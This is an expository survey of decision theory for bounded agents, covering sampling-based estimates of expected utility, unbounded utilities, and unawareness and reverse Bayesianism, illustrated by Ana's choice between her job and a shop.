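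The main axiom applies to two lists of options that lead to the same basic options, the same number of times each, however the tests turn out. If the agent ranks every option in the first list except the last at least as high as its counterpart in the second, she must rank the last one no higher than its counterpart. For example, suppose the first list contains "new post in a boom, present post otherwise" and "present post in a boom, new post otherwise". Whether or not there is a boom, one of these leads to the new post and the other to the present post. The second list, which contains the plain options "new post" and "present post", also leads to one of each. If Ana prefers the first conditional option to the new post, she must rank the second no higher than her present post. Her utilities satisfy this, since the first conditional option has utility 0.75 and the new post 0.65, while the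 second conditional option has utility 0.5 and her present post 0.6.

Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy a version of this axiom if and only if she can be represented as maximising expected utility for some set of states and outcomes, with suitable probabilities and utilities. The modeller constructs these states and outcomes as part of the representation. If the agent's preferences are complete, the model needs only one state for each combination of test results that she considers possible. If they are incomplete, each state can also specify one way of completing them. Answering another question about her preferences then rules out some states, just as news about the economy would.

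The resulting numbers can be even less precise than Jeffrey's. Suppose an agent has only two basic options and one test. She prefers one option to the other, and would rather get the better one if the test is true than if it is false. Her preferences fit any probability above 1/2 that the test is true, and any utilities that rank the better option higher. The modeller can also describe outcomes so finely that the same option has a different utility in every state. Blume and colleagues therefore accept that interpreting the numbers as beliefs and desires makes sense only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

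Blume and colleagues' approach does better than Jeffrey's for agents who fail to see what follows from what. In Jeffrey's theory, logically equivalent propositions are true in the same worlds, so they must have the same utility. Blume and colleagues treat two descriptions as different tests unless the agent herself connects them. They use this to explain a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of those told how many patients out of 100 survived, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those told the equivalent number who died. Someone who has not connected "90 live" with "10 die" can choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other, and still maximise expected utility over her own states.

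Blume and colleagues extend this to failures of logic by allowing states in which a claim and its negation are both true, or neither is. They keep the model finite by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tests. Someone who has not factorised 82,717 could then give different probabilities to "the number on the card is 82,717" and "the number on the card is 181 × 457". A modeller could explain away many real inconsistencies by treating every rewording as a new test, so there should be independent evidence of which connections the agent has missed. Blume and colleagues leave for future work what happens when the agent thinks of a test that was not on the list.

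## Estimating an expectation from some of the hypotheses

Jeffrey's theory lets Ana value "I open a shop" as a whole. To check that value, she has to consider how the shop could turn out, but she can list more possibilities than she has time to think through. A rival might open next door, the council might close the road, or her supplier might go bankrupt, and each combination of these events is a separate hypothesis. She has to estimate an average over all the hypotheses from the ones she evaluates.

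### Leaving out unlikely hypotheses

Suppose Ana compares two options, A and B, using only some of her hypotheses, and that her choice does not affect how likely the hypotheses are. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability of those she leaves out. She rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1, and finds that A is better than B by an average of $g$. If A's average lead on the remaining hypotheses is $d$, its overall lead is

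$$(1-\varepsilon)g + \varepsilon d.$$

If no two utilities differ by more than $R$, then $d$ is at least $-R$. So A is certain to be better if $(1-\varepsilon)g > \varepsilon R$, which we can rearrange as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{g}{g+R}.$$

Ana's estimate of expected utility is 0.05 higher for her present post than for the shop. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the post remains the better choice as long as the hypotheses she left out have a total probability below 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. If utilities can differ by 100, the limit falls to about 0.0005. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the shop would grow into a company with a utility of 100 would raise the shop's expected utility to about 0.65 and reverse her choice.

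These limits are based on the worst case for everything she left out, and she can often justify higher ones. The limit depends on how much more the shop could be worth than her post in one of the hypotheses she left out. If the shop is never worth more than 1 and her post never less than 0.6, the difference is at most 0.4, and the limit rises to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. An illness that would make both options equally bad cannot reverse her choice.

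Ana can find $\varepsilon$ by subtraction if she has a probability for each hypothesis she evaluates, although those probabilities may be too high if there are possibilities she has never thought of. A harder problem is that there may be no short list of likely hypotheses. Suppose twenty independent things each have a 0.9 probability of going as expected. There are about a million combinations of outcomes, and the most likely one, in which everything goes as expected, has a probability of only 0.12. Ana would have to evaluate nearly 6,000 combinations to get $\varepsilon$ below 0.048.

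### Sampling hypotheses at random

She could instead roll a ten-sided die for each of the twenty things, with one face meaning that it does not go as expected. She works out how much the shop would be worth to her in the resulting combination, repeats the process many times and averages the results. Likelier combinations come up more often, so she doesn't need to weight them by their probabilities.

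An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the error of such an average. If the utilities span a range $R$, the probability that the average of $n$ independent samples differs from the true expectation by $t$ or more is at most

$$2e^{-2nt^2/R^2}.$$

For utilities between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, we need $n \geq \ln(40)/0.005$, so 738 samples are enough. With that many, Ana has at least a 95% chance of correctly concluding that the shop is worth less than her post.

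The number of hypotheses does not appear in the formula, so 738 samples would be enough even for a quadrillion combinations. But the number of samples grows with the square of the range of the utilities. If utilities could differ by as much as 100, the formula would require about 7.4 million samples. Halving the error would require four times as many. The inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible distribution of utilities, and about 385 samples would usually be enough for utilities between 0 and 1.

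### When one sample is enough

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue that someone who has many decisions to make may do best to imagine just one possible future for each.

In their basic model, one of two actions is correct, and $p$ is the probability that it is the more promising one, so $p$ is at least 1/2. The agent can't calculate $p$, but she can draw samples of how the world might be. She draws $k$ of them and takes the action that is correct in the majority. If $q$ is the probability that the majority favours the more promising action, her choice is correct with probability

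$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

With one sample, $q$ equals $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, she is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who knows which action is more promising. If all values of $p$ from 1/2 to 1 are equally likely, she would be right 75% of the time on average with unlimited samples. The table gives the averages for smaller numbers of samples. It also gives the reward she earns in the time it takes to carry out one action, if she gains 1 for a correct choice and loses 1 for a wrong one.

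| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Reward if acting takes as long as 5 samples | Reward if acting takes as long as 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

The first sample brings most of the improvement, and later ones soon take more time than they are worth. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If mistakes carry no penalty and a sample takes as long as an action, the agent should guess without sampling. For example, if each takes one second, then in 100 seconds the agent could make 100 guesses between two options and get about 50 right, or sample once before each of 50 choices and get at most 50 right.

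Taking few samples is also best over a wide range of conditions when there are up to 32 options, or when the agent has to estimate a quantity and earns more for a closer answer. Taking many samples is worthwhile mainly when each one is quick and the task is neither too easy nor too hard. Similarly, aiming carefully is worthwhile when throwing a paper ball into a bin across the room, but not when dropping it into a large bin right under your hand or into a bin from the top of the Empire State Building.

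People sometimes act as if they use few samples. In an experiment on sorting objects into two categories, the average answers of more than 100 people matched those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule, but each person's answers looked as if they came from only one or a few rules. Vul and colleagues also compared 25 studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay. When more money depended on guessing well, people chose the better option more consistently, as if they had used more samples (a correlation of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81). This fits the model, but it shows only that people are more careful when stakes are higher. Inferring the number of samples requires assuming that people sample.

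Critics doubt that acting on so few samples counts as approximating ideal reasoning. In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational?*, Levy (2023) calls the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality "simply mistaken" on a reasonable understanding of approximation. The criticism is right about the estimates. If Ana imagines one future for her shop, she will estimate its utility as 0 or 1, when it is really 0.55. But her choices can be nearly as good as an ideal reasoner's. She would open the shop 55% of the time and lose 0.05 each time, for an average loss of 0.0275. That is the most she could gain from further thought, which might not be worth the effort.

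More samples do not always help. If Ana imagines three futures and the shop thrives in two of them, she will estimate its utility as 0.67 and open it. The chance that it thrives in at least two is 57%, so she makes the mistake slightly more often than with one sample. She would need many more samples to reliably tell 0.55 from 0.6. The argument about speed also doesn't fit her situation well, since she isn't going to make dozens of career decisions in a row.

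### Sampling extreme outcomes more often

A few samples can also miss a rare disaster. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu's *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* gives the example of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. The player has a 5/6 chance of a thrill worth 1 and a 1/6 chance of a death worth −10⁹. She would need 51 ordinary samples to be 99.99% sure of imagining death at least once and so refusing to play. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of an equally bad result and otherwise makes almost no difference, its expected utility is about −1,000. The chance that $n$ samples all miss the disaster is $(1 - 10^{-6})^n$, so an agent would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of considering it.

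Lieder and colleagues propose that people sample outcomes in proportion to both their probability and how extreme they are:

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar u|.$$

Here $\bar u$ is a reference point. Ideally it would be the expected utility of the action, but that is what the agent is trying to find, so she uses something like the average result of similar decisions in the past. After drawing outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_s$, she corrects for having drawn extreme ones too often by giving them less weight:

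$$\hat U = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,u(o_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{|u(o_j) - \bar u|}.$$

With $\bar u = 0$, a single sample is almost always death in the roulette example, and it is the one-in-a-million disaster more than 99.8% of the time.

The estimate is biased because the correction is incomplete when there are few samples. With only one sample, the weight cancels out, so the player estimates the utility of Russian roulette as −10⁹. This is about six times as bad as the true utility, but it still leads her to the right decision. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because the estimates vary much less from one set of samples to another. The bias also shrinks faster than the random error as the number of samples grows.

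To choose between two options, the agent samples hypotheses in proportion to their probability times the difference in utility between the options, and counts which option does better more often. The shop beats Ana's post by 0.4 if it thrives and falls short by 0.6 if it fails. She samples these two results in the ratio 0.55 × 0.4 to 0.45 × 0.6, or 0.22 to 0.27, so 55% of her samples favour her post. Sampling by probability alone would favour the shop 55% of the time. The difference between 0.27 and 0.22 is the 0.05 by which her post is better, so under this rule the better option always does better in more than half of the samples on average. Taking more samples this way makes her more likely to choose correctly.

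To sample this way, however, the agent has to find the extreme outcomes without first searching through every outcome. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people can do this from memory, because they remember extreme events more strongly. Memory would not help Ana with a disaster she has never experienced or heard about.

In one of their experiments, 78 people estimated how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015. The more extreme an event seemed to them, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated the frequency of suicide by 927% but that of divorce by only 27%. But the extreme events were mostly rare, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. Earlier experiments by Madan and colleagues avoid this problem because the extreme and moderate results were equally common. People chose between doors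 that gave points, and afterwards they recalled the extreme results first and overestimated how often they had occurred.

The model has had mixed success at predicting choices between gambles. On 60 problems from a prediction competition, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the standard version of prospect theory and about 0.012 for the two best models. The model also narrowly reproduces the usual answers to Allais's choices, with a 56% preference in one choice and 50.4% in the other. When people learn the chances from experience, they often give rare outcomes too little weight, as one would expect if they relied on a few ordinary samples.

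### Searching through many options

An agent may also have too many options to examine. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a chooser who starts with a probability $Q(x)$ of picking each option $x$ and, by thinking, changes it to $P(x)$. The best $P$ for such a chooser maximises

$$\sum_x P(x)U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

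The first sum is her expected utility. The second measures how far thinking has moved her from her initial tendencies, and $1/\alpha$ is the price in utility of each unit of that change. The solution is

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_{y} Q(y)e^{\alpha U(y)}}.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, she keeps her initial tendencies. As $\alpha$ grows, she becomes more likely to choose the best option. The table shows this for Ana's three options, using 0.65 for the new post and equal initial probabilities.

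| $\alpha$ | Present post | New post | Shop | Expected utility | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.616 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.646 | 2.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.650 | 3 |

The last column comes from a simple way to make such a choice. Ana draws an option at random using $Q$ and accepts it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x) - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the utility of the best option. If she rejects it, she draws again. On average, this takes

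$$\frac{e^{\alpha U^*}}{\sum_x Q(x)e^{\alpha U(x)}}$$

draws. What matters is how common good options are, so with a million options she would need no more draws than with a thousand if the proportion of good ones were the same. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that more searching improved the result by less and less.

They also do not have the agent choose the best balance between utility and the effort of thinking, because finding that balance would be another optimisation problem that takes effort, and so on without end. Instead, their agent tries to maximise utility until something interrupts her at a moment she cannot predict. An observer can then describe her choice as a trade-off, although she never calculated one.

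The model's central assumption is that a single number, $\alpha$, can represent every limit on the agent's time, memory and attention. We cannot use $\alpha$ to compare how rational different people are, because it depends on the scale of their utilities. If Ana doubled all her utilities, her preferences would stay the same, but she would have to halve $\alpha$ to keep the same choice probabilities. The procedure also requires her to know how good the best option could be, and to find the utility of each option she draws. For the shop, that utility is itself an average over many hypotheses.

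### When approximation is also hard

All the sampling methods assume that Ana can draw hypotheses with the right probabilities. This is easy if she works forwards from causes to effects, for example by first picking the state of the economy, then the level of local trade, then whether her shop thrives. It can be much harder once she has evidence about the effects.

*The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) surveys how hard such estimates are. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, with the probabilities for each. Without evidence, sampling forwards efficiently estimates any probability to within a fixed error. With evidence, one can sample forwards and discard every sample that conflicts with it. But if the evidence had a prior probability of one in a million, getting 738 usable samples would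 take about 738 million attempts.

Cleverer methods can do better in particular cases, but probably not in all of them. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability given some evidence is NP-hard, even with only one piece of evidence and any allowed error below 1/2. No one knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. If they are right, no efficient method can guarantee a smaller error in every case than always answering "1/2", which is off by at most 1/2. The same holds for expected utilities, because the probability of an event is the expected utility of a gamble worth 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise.

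The problem is hard even without evidence if the error must be small relative to the probability. We could use such an estimate to tell whether the probability is exactly zero, which is NP-hard to determine. Relative accuracy matters when utilities are large. If a disaster has a utility of −10⁹, an error of 0.01 in its probability changes the expected utility by ten million.

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij criticise psychologists who say that the mind copes with hard calculations by approximating them. Finding the most probable explanation of some observations is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. Fast approximations work well only on some problems, and Kwisthout and colleagues think that researchers should identify which ones. For example, the most probable explanation is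 easy to find if the network's connections are close to those of a tree. Similarly, a bounded agent may be able to estimate expectations well in familiar kinds of decision without a method that works for every kind.

### Expectations that never settle

The limits on $\varepsilon$ and on sampling error also require a limit on utilities. As $R$ grows, $g/(g+R)$ approaches 0, so if utilities have no limit, no probability is small enough to ignore safely.

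In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes $n$ tosses, the result is worth $2^n$ to the agent. Since the probability of that is $1/2^n$, each possible value of $n$ adds 1 to the expected utility. Her total is therefore 10 after she considers ten of these hypotheses, and 1,000 after she considers a thousand. Sampling doesn't give a stable estimate either, because the average result typically rises by about 10 each time she multiplies the number of samples by a thousand.

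In a variant that philosophers call the Pasadena game, the result is worth $2^n/n$ if $n$ is odd and $-2^n/n$ if it is even. The contributions to the expected utility are then

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots$$

If Ana adds the terms in this order, the total approaches 0.69, so she should prefer the gamble to her present post, which is worth 0.6. If she repeatedly takes one positive term and then two negative ones, the total approaches 0.35, and she should keep her post. Both orders eventually include every term. Other orders can give any total, and the theory gives no reason to treat any one order as correct.

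These gambles are artificial, but Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that the problem can affect every option an agent has. In his proof, a program can calculate a positive lower bound on the probability the agent gives to each computable hypothesis that fits her evidence. If the size of her utilities also grows without limit, at least as fast as some computable function, none of her actions has a well-defined expected utility. This is because, as programs get longer, the largest outcomes they can describe grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

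### Limiting utilities or ignoring small chances

One remedy is to require that utilities have an upper and a lower limit, as they do in Savage's theory. Every gamble then has an expected utility, which doesn't depend on the order in which the agent adds up the terms. But near the upper limit, she must become almost indifferent to further improvements. Suppose she values saving $n$ people at $n/(n+100)$, which is always below 1. Saving 10,000 people for certain is worth about 0.9901 to her. She would prefer this to a gamble with a 99% chance of saving a billion people, or any larger number, and a 1% chance of saving no one. Replacing 100 with a larger number would only move the problem to larger groups.

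A limit on utilities may also be too high to be useful. If utilities can differ by as much as 100, Ana can still ignore only hypotheses with a total probability below 0.0005. And in Jeffrey's theory, limiting utilities means that the agent's preferences no longer determine its probabilities uniquely.

Another remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The St Petersburg gamble is then worth 19 if the agent ignores any outcome less likely than one in a million, and 29 if her threshold is one in a billion. She has no obvious reason to choose one threshold over the other. What she ignores also depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. Ana thinks it 55% likely that her shop will thrive, but she could divide that outcome into a million more detailed ones, each with a probability below one in a million, and then ignore them all.

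She can avoid the problem of description by ranking the results from worst to best and ignoring only the most extreme ones at each end, up to a total probability of one in a million. Dividing a result into versions with the same utility then makes no difference. But small risks can still add up over many decisions. A bus company that ignored a one-in-two-million risk of a fatal crash on each journey would ignore a risk of almost 10% over 200,000 journeys.

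The limit $g/(g+R)$ depends on how much the agent could lose and how close the options are, so it avoids a fixed threshold. It also applies to the total probability of everything she leaves out, so dividing hypotheses more finely does not help her ignore them. But it is above zero only if utilities are bounded, so an agent who rejects such a bound cannot use the limit to justify ignoring anything.

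## Possibilities the agent has not thought of

If Ana leaves out hypotheses that she could list but has no time to examine, she can estimate their total probability, ε. She has no such method for possibilities she has never thought of.

### Unawareness and low probability

Ana thinks a lorry is very unlikely to crash into her shop, but she can say roughly how unlikely, and whether she would pay £1 for a ticket worth £1,000 if it happened. Columbus could not have done this for the discovery of America. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, suppose that he considered sinking, turning back, losing ships and reaching India, but he could not have included a new continent. Being unaware of a possibility differs from giving it a probability of zero, because someone who gives it zero will refuse to pay anything for a bet on it, while Columbus had not thought of any such bet.

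Elicitation cannot cover a possibility the agent has not thought of, because describing a gamble on it to her makes her aware of it. Bayes' rule does not help either, because it only moves probability between possibilities she already has in mind.

Sometimes the agent knows about each of the things involved but not how they are connected. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. Karni and Vierø treat the link between the bowls and the fever as one that the doctors could have conceived of but took to be impossible. A probability of zero does describe the agent's state of mind in this case, but Bayes' rule still cannot raise that probability.

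### "Something else"

An agent who suspects that her list is incomplete can add the entry "something else". The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. It makes the list exhaustive, but she then has to estimate how probable it is and how likely any new evidence would be if it were true.

Suppose Ana gives "something else" a probability of 0.1 and reduces the others in proportion, to 0.495 for a thriving shop and 0.405 for a failed one. Her first month's takings are good. She thinks this had a probability of 0.8 if the shop is going to thrive and 0.2 if it is going to fail, but she can't say how likely it was if something else is going to happen. That last probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so her new probability of a thriving shop could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.83. Whatever its value, thriving is nearly five times as likely as failing. Including "something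 else" therefore doesn't affect how she compares the two hypotheses she has thought of, but it prevents her from calculating their exact probabilities.

She may be able to use experience to roughly estimate the probability of an outcome that is not on her list. If two of her last twenty big plans ended in such an outcome, 0.1 is a reasonable guess, and she can make it without describing the next surprise. The utility is harder to estimate, because her past surprises may have ranged from an inheritance to a flood, which makes their average a poor guide to the next one. "Something else" may also mean something quite different if she opens a shop than if she keeps her job.

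Many philosophers regard catch-all propositions as defective and conclude that standard Bayesian theory cannot handle growing awareness. De Canson rejects this argument in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. On de Canson's "refinement view", an agent's awareness grows when she becomes able to tell more possibilities apart. If Ana hears of a new way her shop could turn out, she divides a possibility she already had, perhaps only under the name "something else". She doesn't need to create possibilities from nothing, but she still has to decide how much probability to give each part.

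### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose a friend tells Ana that a national chain has been buying small shops and keeping the owners on as managers. She had never considered this possibility, which counts neither as a thriving shop of her own nor as a failed one. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, she should take probability from her old states while keeping the ratios between them the same. If she gives the new state a probability of 0.2, the probability of each old state falls by a fifth.

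| State | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The shop thrives | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| The shop fails | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| A chain buys the shop | not considered | 0.20 |

The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If Ana later learned that the chain had stopped buying shops, applying Bayes' rule to the probabilities in the last column would give her those in the first.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Under their main axiom, if two acts have the same consequences in all the new states, the agent must rank them as she ranked the corresponding acts before the discovery. Before she heard about the chain, Ana would have been indifferent between an improvement worth 0.09 if the shop thrived and one worth 0.11 if it failed, since 0.55 × 0.09 = 0.45 × 0.11. Neither improvement has any effect if a chain buys the shop, so she must still be indifferent. She can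 be only if her probabilities that the shop thrives and that it fails remain in the ratio 11 to 9.

In their model, a state is a list of what each option would lead to. Two options with two possible consequences each give four states. Adding a third consequence raises the number from four to nine, while adding a third option raises it from four to eight, because each old state splits in two according to what the new option would lead to. The agent then divides each old state's probability between its two versions. If she instead discovers that an option can lead to a consequence she had thought impossible for it, the number of states she can conceive of stays the same. She shifts probability to states that previously had none, taking it from the other states in proportion to what each had.

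The rule does not determine the new state's probability. Suppose being bought out is worth 0.9 to Ana. If she gives it a probability of 0.2, opening the shop is worth 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.62, more than her present post, which is worth 0.6. If she gives it a probability of 0.1, opening the shop is worth only 0.585. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities an agent starts with either. That is a fair defence of their theory, but it still leaves Ana without help in judging the probability that decides whether opening the shop is the better choice.

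### Utilities for new consequences

Once Ana can describe being bought out, she can use a standard gamble to find its utility, here 0.9. Karni and Vierø assume that her ranking of gambles with known chances over the old consequences stays the same, so she adds the new number to her scale and leaves the others unchanged.

This is reasonable if the old descriptions covered everything she cared about. But a discovery can change how she sees the old consequences. If she now thinks a chain may try to drive a thriving shop out of business, having one may seem less attractive, and she might want a 0.7 chance of it instead of 0.6 before giving up her post. Her whole scale would then need revising, since a thriving shop is one of its two fixed points.

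The experimental evidence is mixed. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) reports in a note that Ma and Schipper tested the assumption and could not reject it, while Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that people's attitudes to risk changed after they had dealt with an environment whose possible states they did not fully know. Ma and Schipper suspect that the people in that study still thought there were states they didn't know about. If so, the change may have reflected their attitude to the unknown rather than to risk.

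### Discoveries that change the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, accept that the rule is compelling under its advocates' assumptions but deny that rationality requires it in general. They imagine someone deciding whether to go to a cinema without knowing what is on. She thinks the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French. Then she realises that her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. Under reverse Bayesianism, German must remain twice as likely as French.

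This looks wrong if we add some details. Suppose she has always known that the owner chooses films for a class of beginners, and that few easy German films exist. Neither fact seemed relevant until she thought about difficulty, but now they make French more likely. She has learned no new fact about the cinema, which counts against the defence that her awareness first grew and preserved the ratio, and that ordinary learning then changed it. Steele and Stefánsson argue that growing awareness may also change how an agent understands the relations between her old propositions, so there is no clear line between the beliefs that the discovery affects and those it doesn't.

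Mahtani (2020) supports the objection with two examples in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, "the singer is a tenant" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the landlord must stay as likely as Bob and as likely as "a tenant", then Bob and "a tenant" must have the same probability, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant.

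Steele and Stefánsson's own version of the rule avoids this result. It preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two propositions only if either both are incompatible with everything the agent has just become aware of, or supposing that one of those new propositions is true would not change the ratio. The landlord and Bob meet the first condition, but "a tenant" does not. So you can give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems right.

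In Mahtani's second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule still requires them to be equally likely. If you give Stonehenge 0.1, heads and the lion get 0.45 each, which makes the probability of tails 0.55 even though you know the coin is fair. You should instead keep heads at 0.5 and lower the lion to 0.4.

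The two examples have the same logical form but need different answers. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction will save the rule, and that we have to consider how an agent was already disposed to regard propositions she was unaware of. Before you heard of Stonehenge, you were presumably disposed to give tails a probability of 0.5 whatever its design. You were not disposed to give the same probability to the singer being a tenant however many tenants there were.

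Ana's answer also depends on where her numbers came from. Suppose she based her 0.55 on how many local shops were still open after five years, including those that chains had bought. Then the new state resembles the Stonehenge coin, and she should take its 0.2 entirely from the 0.55. That leaves 0.35 for a thriving shop of her own and 0.45 for a failed one. Opening the shop is then worth 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53, compared with 0.62 under the old ratios, and she should keep her post.

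One defence is that the new possibility first enters with a probability of zero, which changes no ratios, and that the agent raises it afterwards. Mahtani answers that the second step cannot be ordinary Bayesian updating, which never raises a probability from zero. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) describes two different stages, in which the agent first revises what she is aware of and only then extends her beliefs to the new possibility. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. This seems the most promising reply. If the first stage settles that Stonehenge is a kind of tails, the agent can divide the probability of tails and leave heads alone. But she must then work out how the old and new possibilities fit together, and the ratio rule does not help with that.

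### Expecting a discovery

An agent who follows reverse Bayesianism in its original form treats her current list as complete, even if discoveries have often surprised her. In their later paper, Karni and Vierø add a consequence called "none of the above" to the agent's list. This consequence may turn out to be one thing, many things or nothing.

They illustrate this with two medicines for high cholesterol. Each may succeed, fail, or have an effect that no one can yet describe ("none of the above"), so there are nine states. In four of them, each medicine either succeeds or fails. Nobody then finds out what "none of the above" refers to, so nobody could deliver it as a prize, and the agent cannot have a meaningful preference for a gamble that promises it in those states. In the other five, at least one medicine has a new effect, so a person who had promised to deliver "whatever it turns out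 to be" could keep that promise.

Karni and Vierø therefore allow gambles that give the unknown consequence only in those five states. To measure the utility of the unknown consequence, the agent supposes that something new will turn up and compares receiving it with gambles that have known chances of success and failure. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she maximises expected utility with one extra number, the utility of the unknown, which is high if she finds the unknown exciting and low if she fears it.

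A patient can use this number to choose between the medicines. Suppose one has been in use for years and has a 0.65 chance of success and no chance of unknown effects. The other has a 0.6 chance of success, a 0.3 chance of failure and a 0.1 chance of something unknown. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old medicine is worth 0.65 and the new one 0.6 + 0.1 × u(unknown), so the new one is better only if the unknown is worth more than 0.5. A patient who ignored the unknown and rescaled the other chances to sum to 1 would value the new medicine at 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and choose it.

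In this model, a discovery can also raise or lower the agent's estimate of how much remains undiscovered. When explorers mapped a new region, there was less left to find. The discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA answered some questions but suggested that people knew even less than they had thought. Karni and Vierø treat their earlier rule as a special case of this model.

The model gives the unknown a single utility, which must not depend on what the agent would get in the other states. This assumption is plausible for two similar medicines but less plausible for Ana, who might welcome surprises in a new city but dread them in a business that holds her savings.

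### When an incomplete model is good enough

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when an agent who considers only some of the relevant propositions will choose as she would if she were aware of them all. Let $u_1$ be the utility of what results from the events and decisions she has considered, and $u_2$ the utility of what results from the rest. Their first condition is that the two combine as

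$$u = u_1 + u_2 + k\,u_1u_2,$$

where $k$ is a constant and both $1 + ku_1$ and $1 + ku_2$ are always positive. If $k$ is 0, the matters she has overlooked simply add or subtract something that doesn't depend on her present choice. She can then choose the option with the highest expected $u_1$, and no further condition is necessary.

If $k$ is not 0, we can rewrite the formula as

$$1 + ku = (1 + ku_1)(1 + ku_2).$$

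Grant and Quiggin also require the events she has considered to be probabilistically independent of those she hasn't. The expectation of the product therefore equals the product of the expectations, so the events she has overlooked multiply the value of every option by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

An example shows why independence matters. Suppose Ana has not thought about an epidemic, which has a probability of 0.45 and would halve the gap in utility between each outcome and bankruptcy (−0.25). If the epidemic is equally likely whether or not her shop would thrive, the value of her post falls from 0.6 to about 0.41 and that of the shop from 0.55 to 0.37, so she should still keep her post. But if the epidemic comes exactly when the shop would fail anyway, her post is still worth 0.41, while the shop is worth 0.49. She should then open the shop, because the epidemic would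 affect it only when she has little left to lose.

Grant and Quiggin extend the result to an agent who becomes aware of more propositions over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, her greater awareness will never lead her to think that another choice would have been better given the information she had at the time. Pointing out new possibilities to her would only give her more to calculate. A person meets the first condition if she cares only about her total wealth and her willingness to take a given gamble does not change as she gets richer. She can assess an investment without thinking about the rest of her finances, if the two are independent.

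Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". The conditions fail, for instance, if Ana has overlooked that her father may need care, since that would matter much more if she had moved to another city. She also cannot directly check whether the conditions hold for possibilities she has never thought of, a difficulty Savage faced with his test for small worlds. But she can ask whether past surprises affected all her options alike.

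### Decision trees that grow new branches

Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, objects to describing unknown possibilities with a complete set of conceivable states, even one that includes "none of the above". He compares such a set to the Aleph in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a point that contains every other point in the universe. His own model begins with a decision tree, a diagram in which some branches represent the agent's choices and others represent events outside her control. In principle, she evaluates a tree by working back from its end to the decision she faces now, averaging over events and taking the best branch at each choice.

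Most real decision trees are too large to analyse in full, so the agent cuts off some branches. At each cut she writes down her estimate of the expected utility she would have found by analysing the missing part. A chess player does this when she looks four moves ahead and judges the resulting position.

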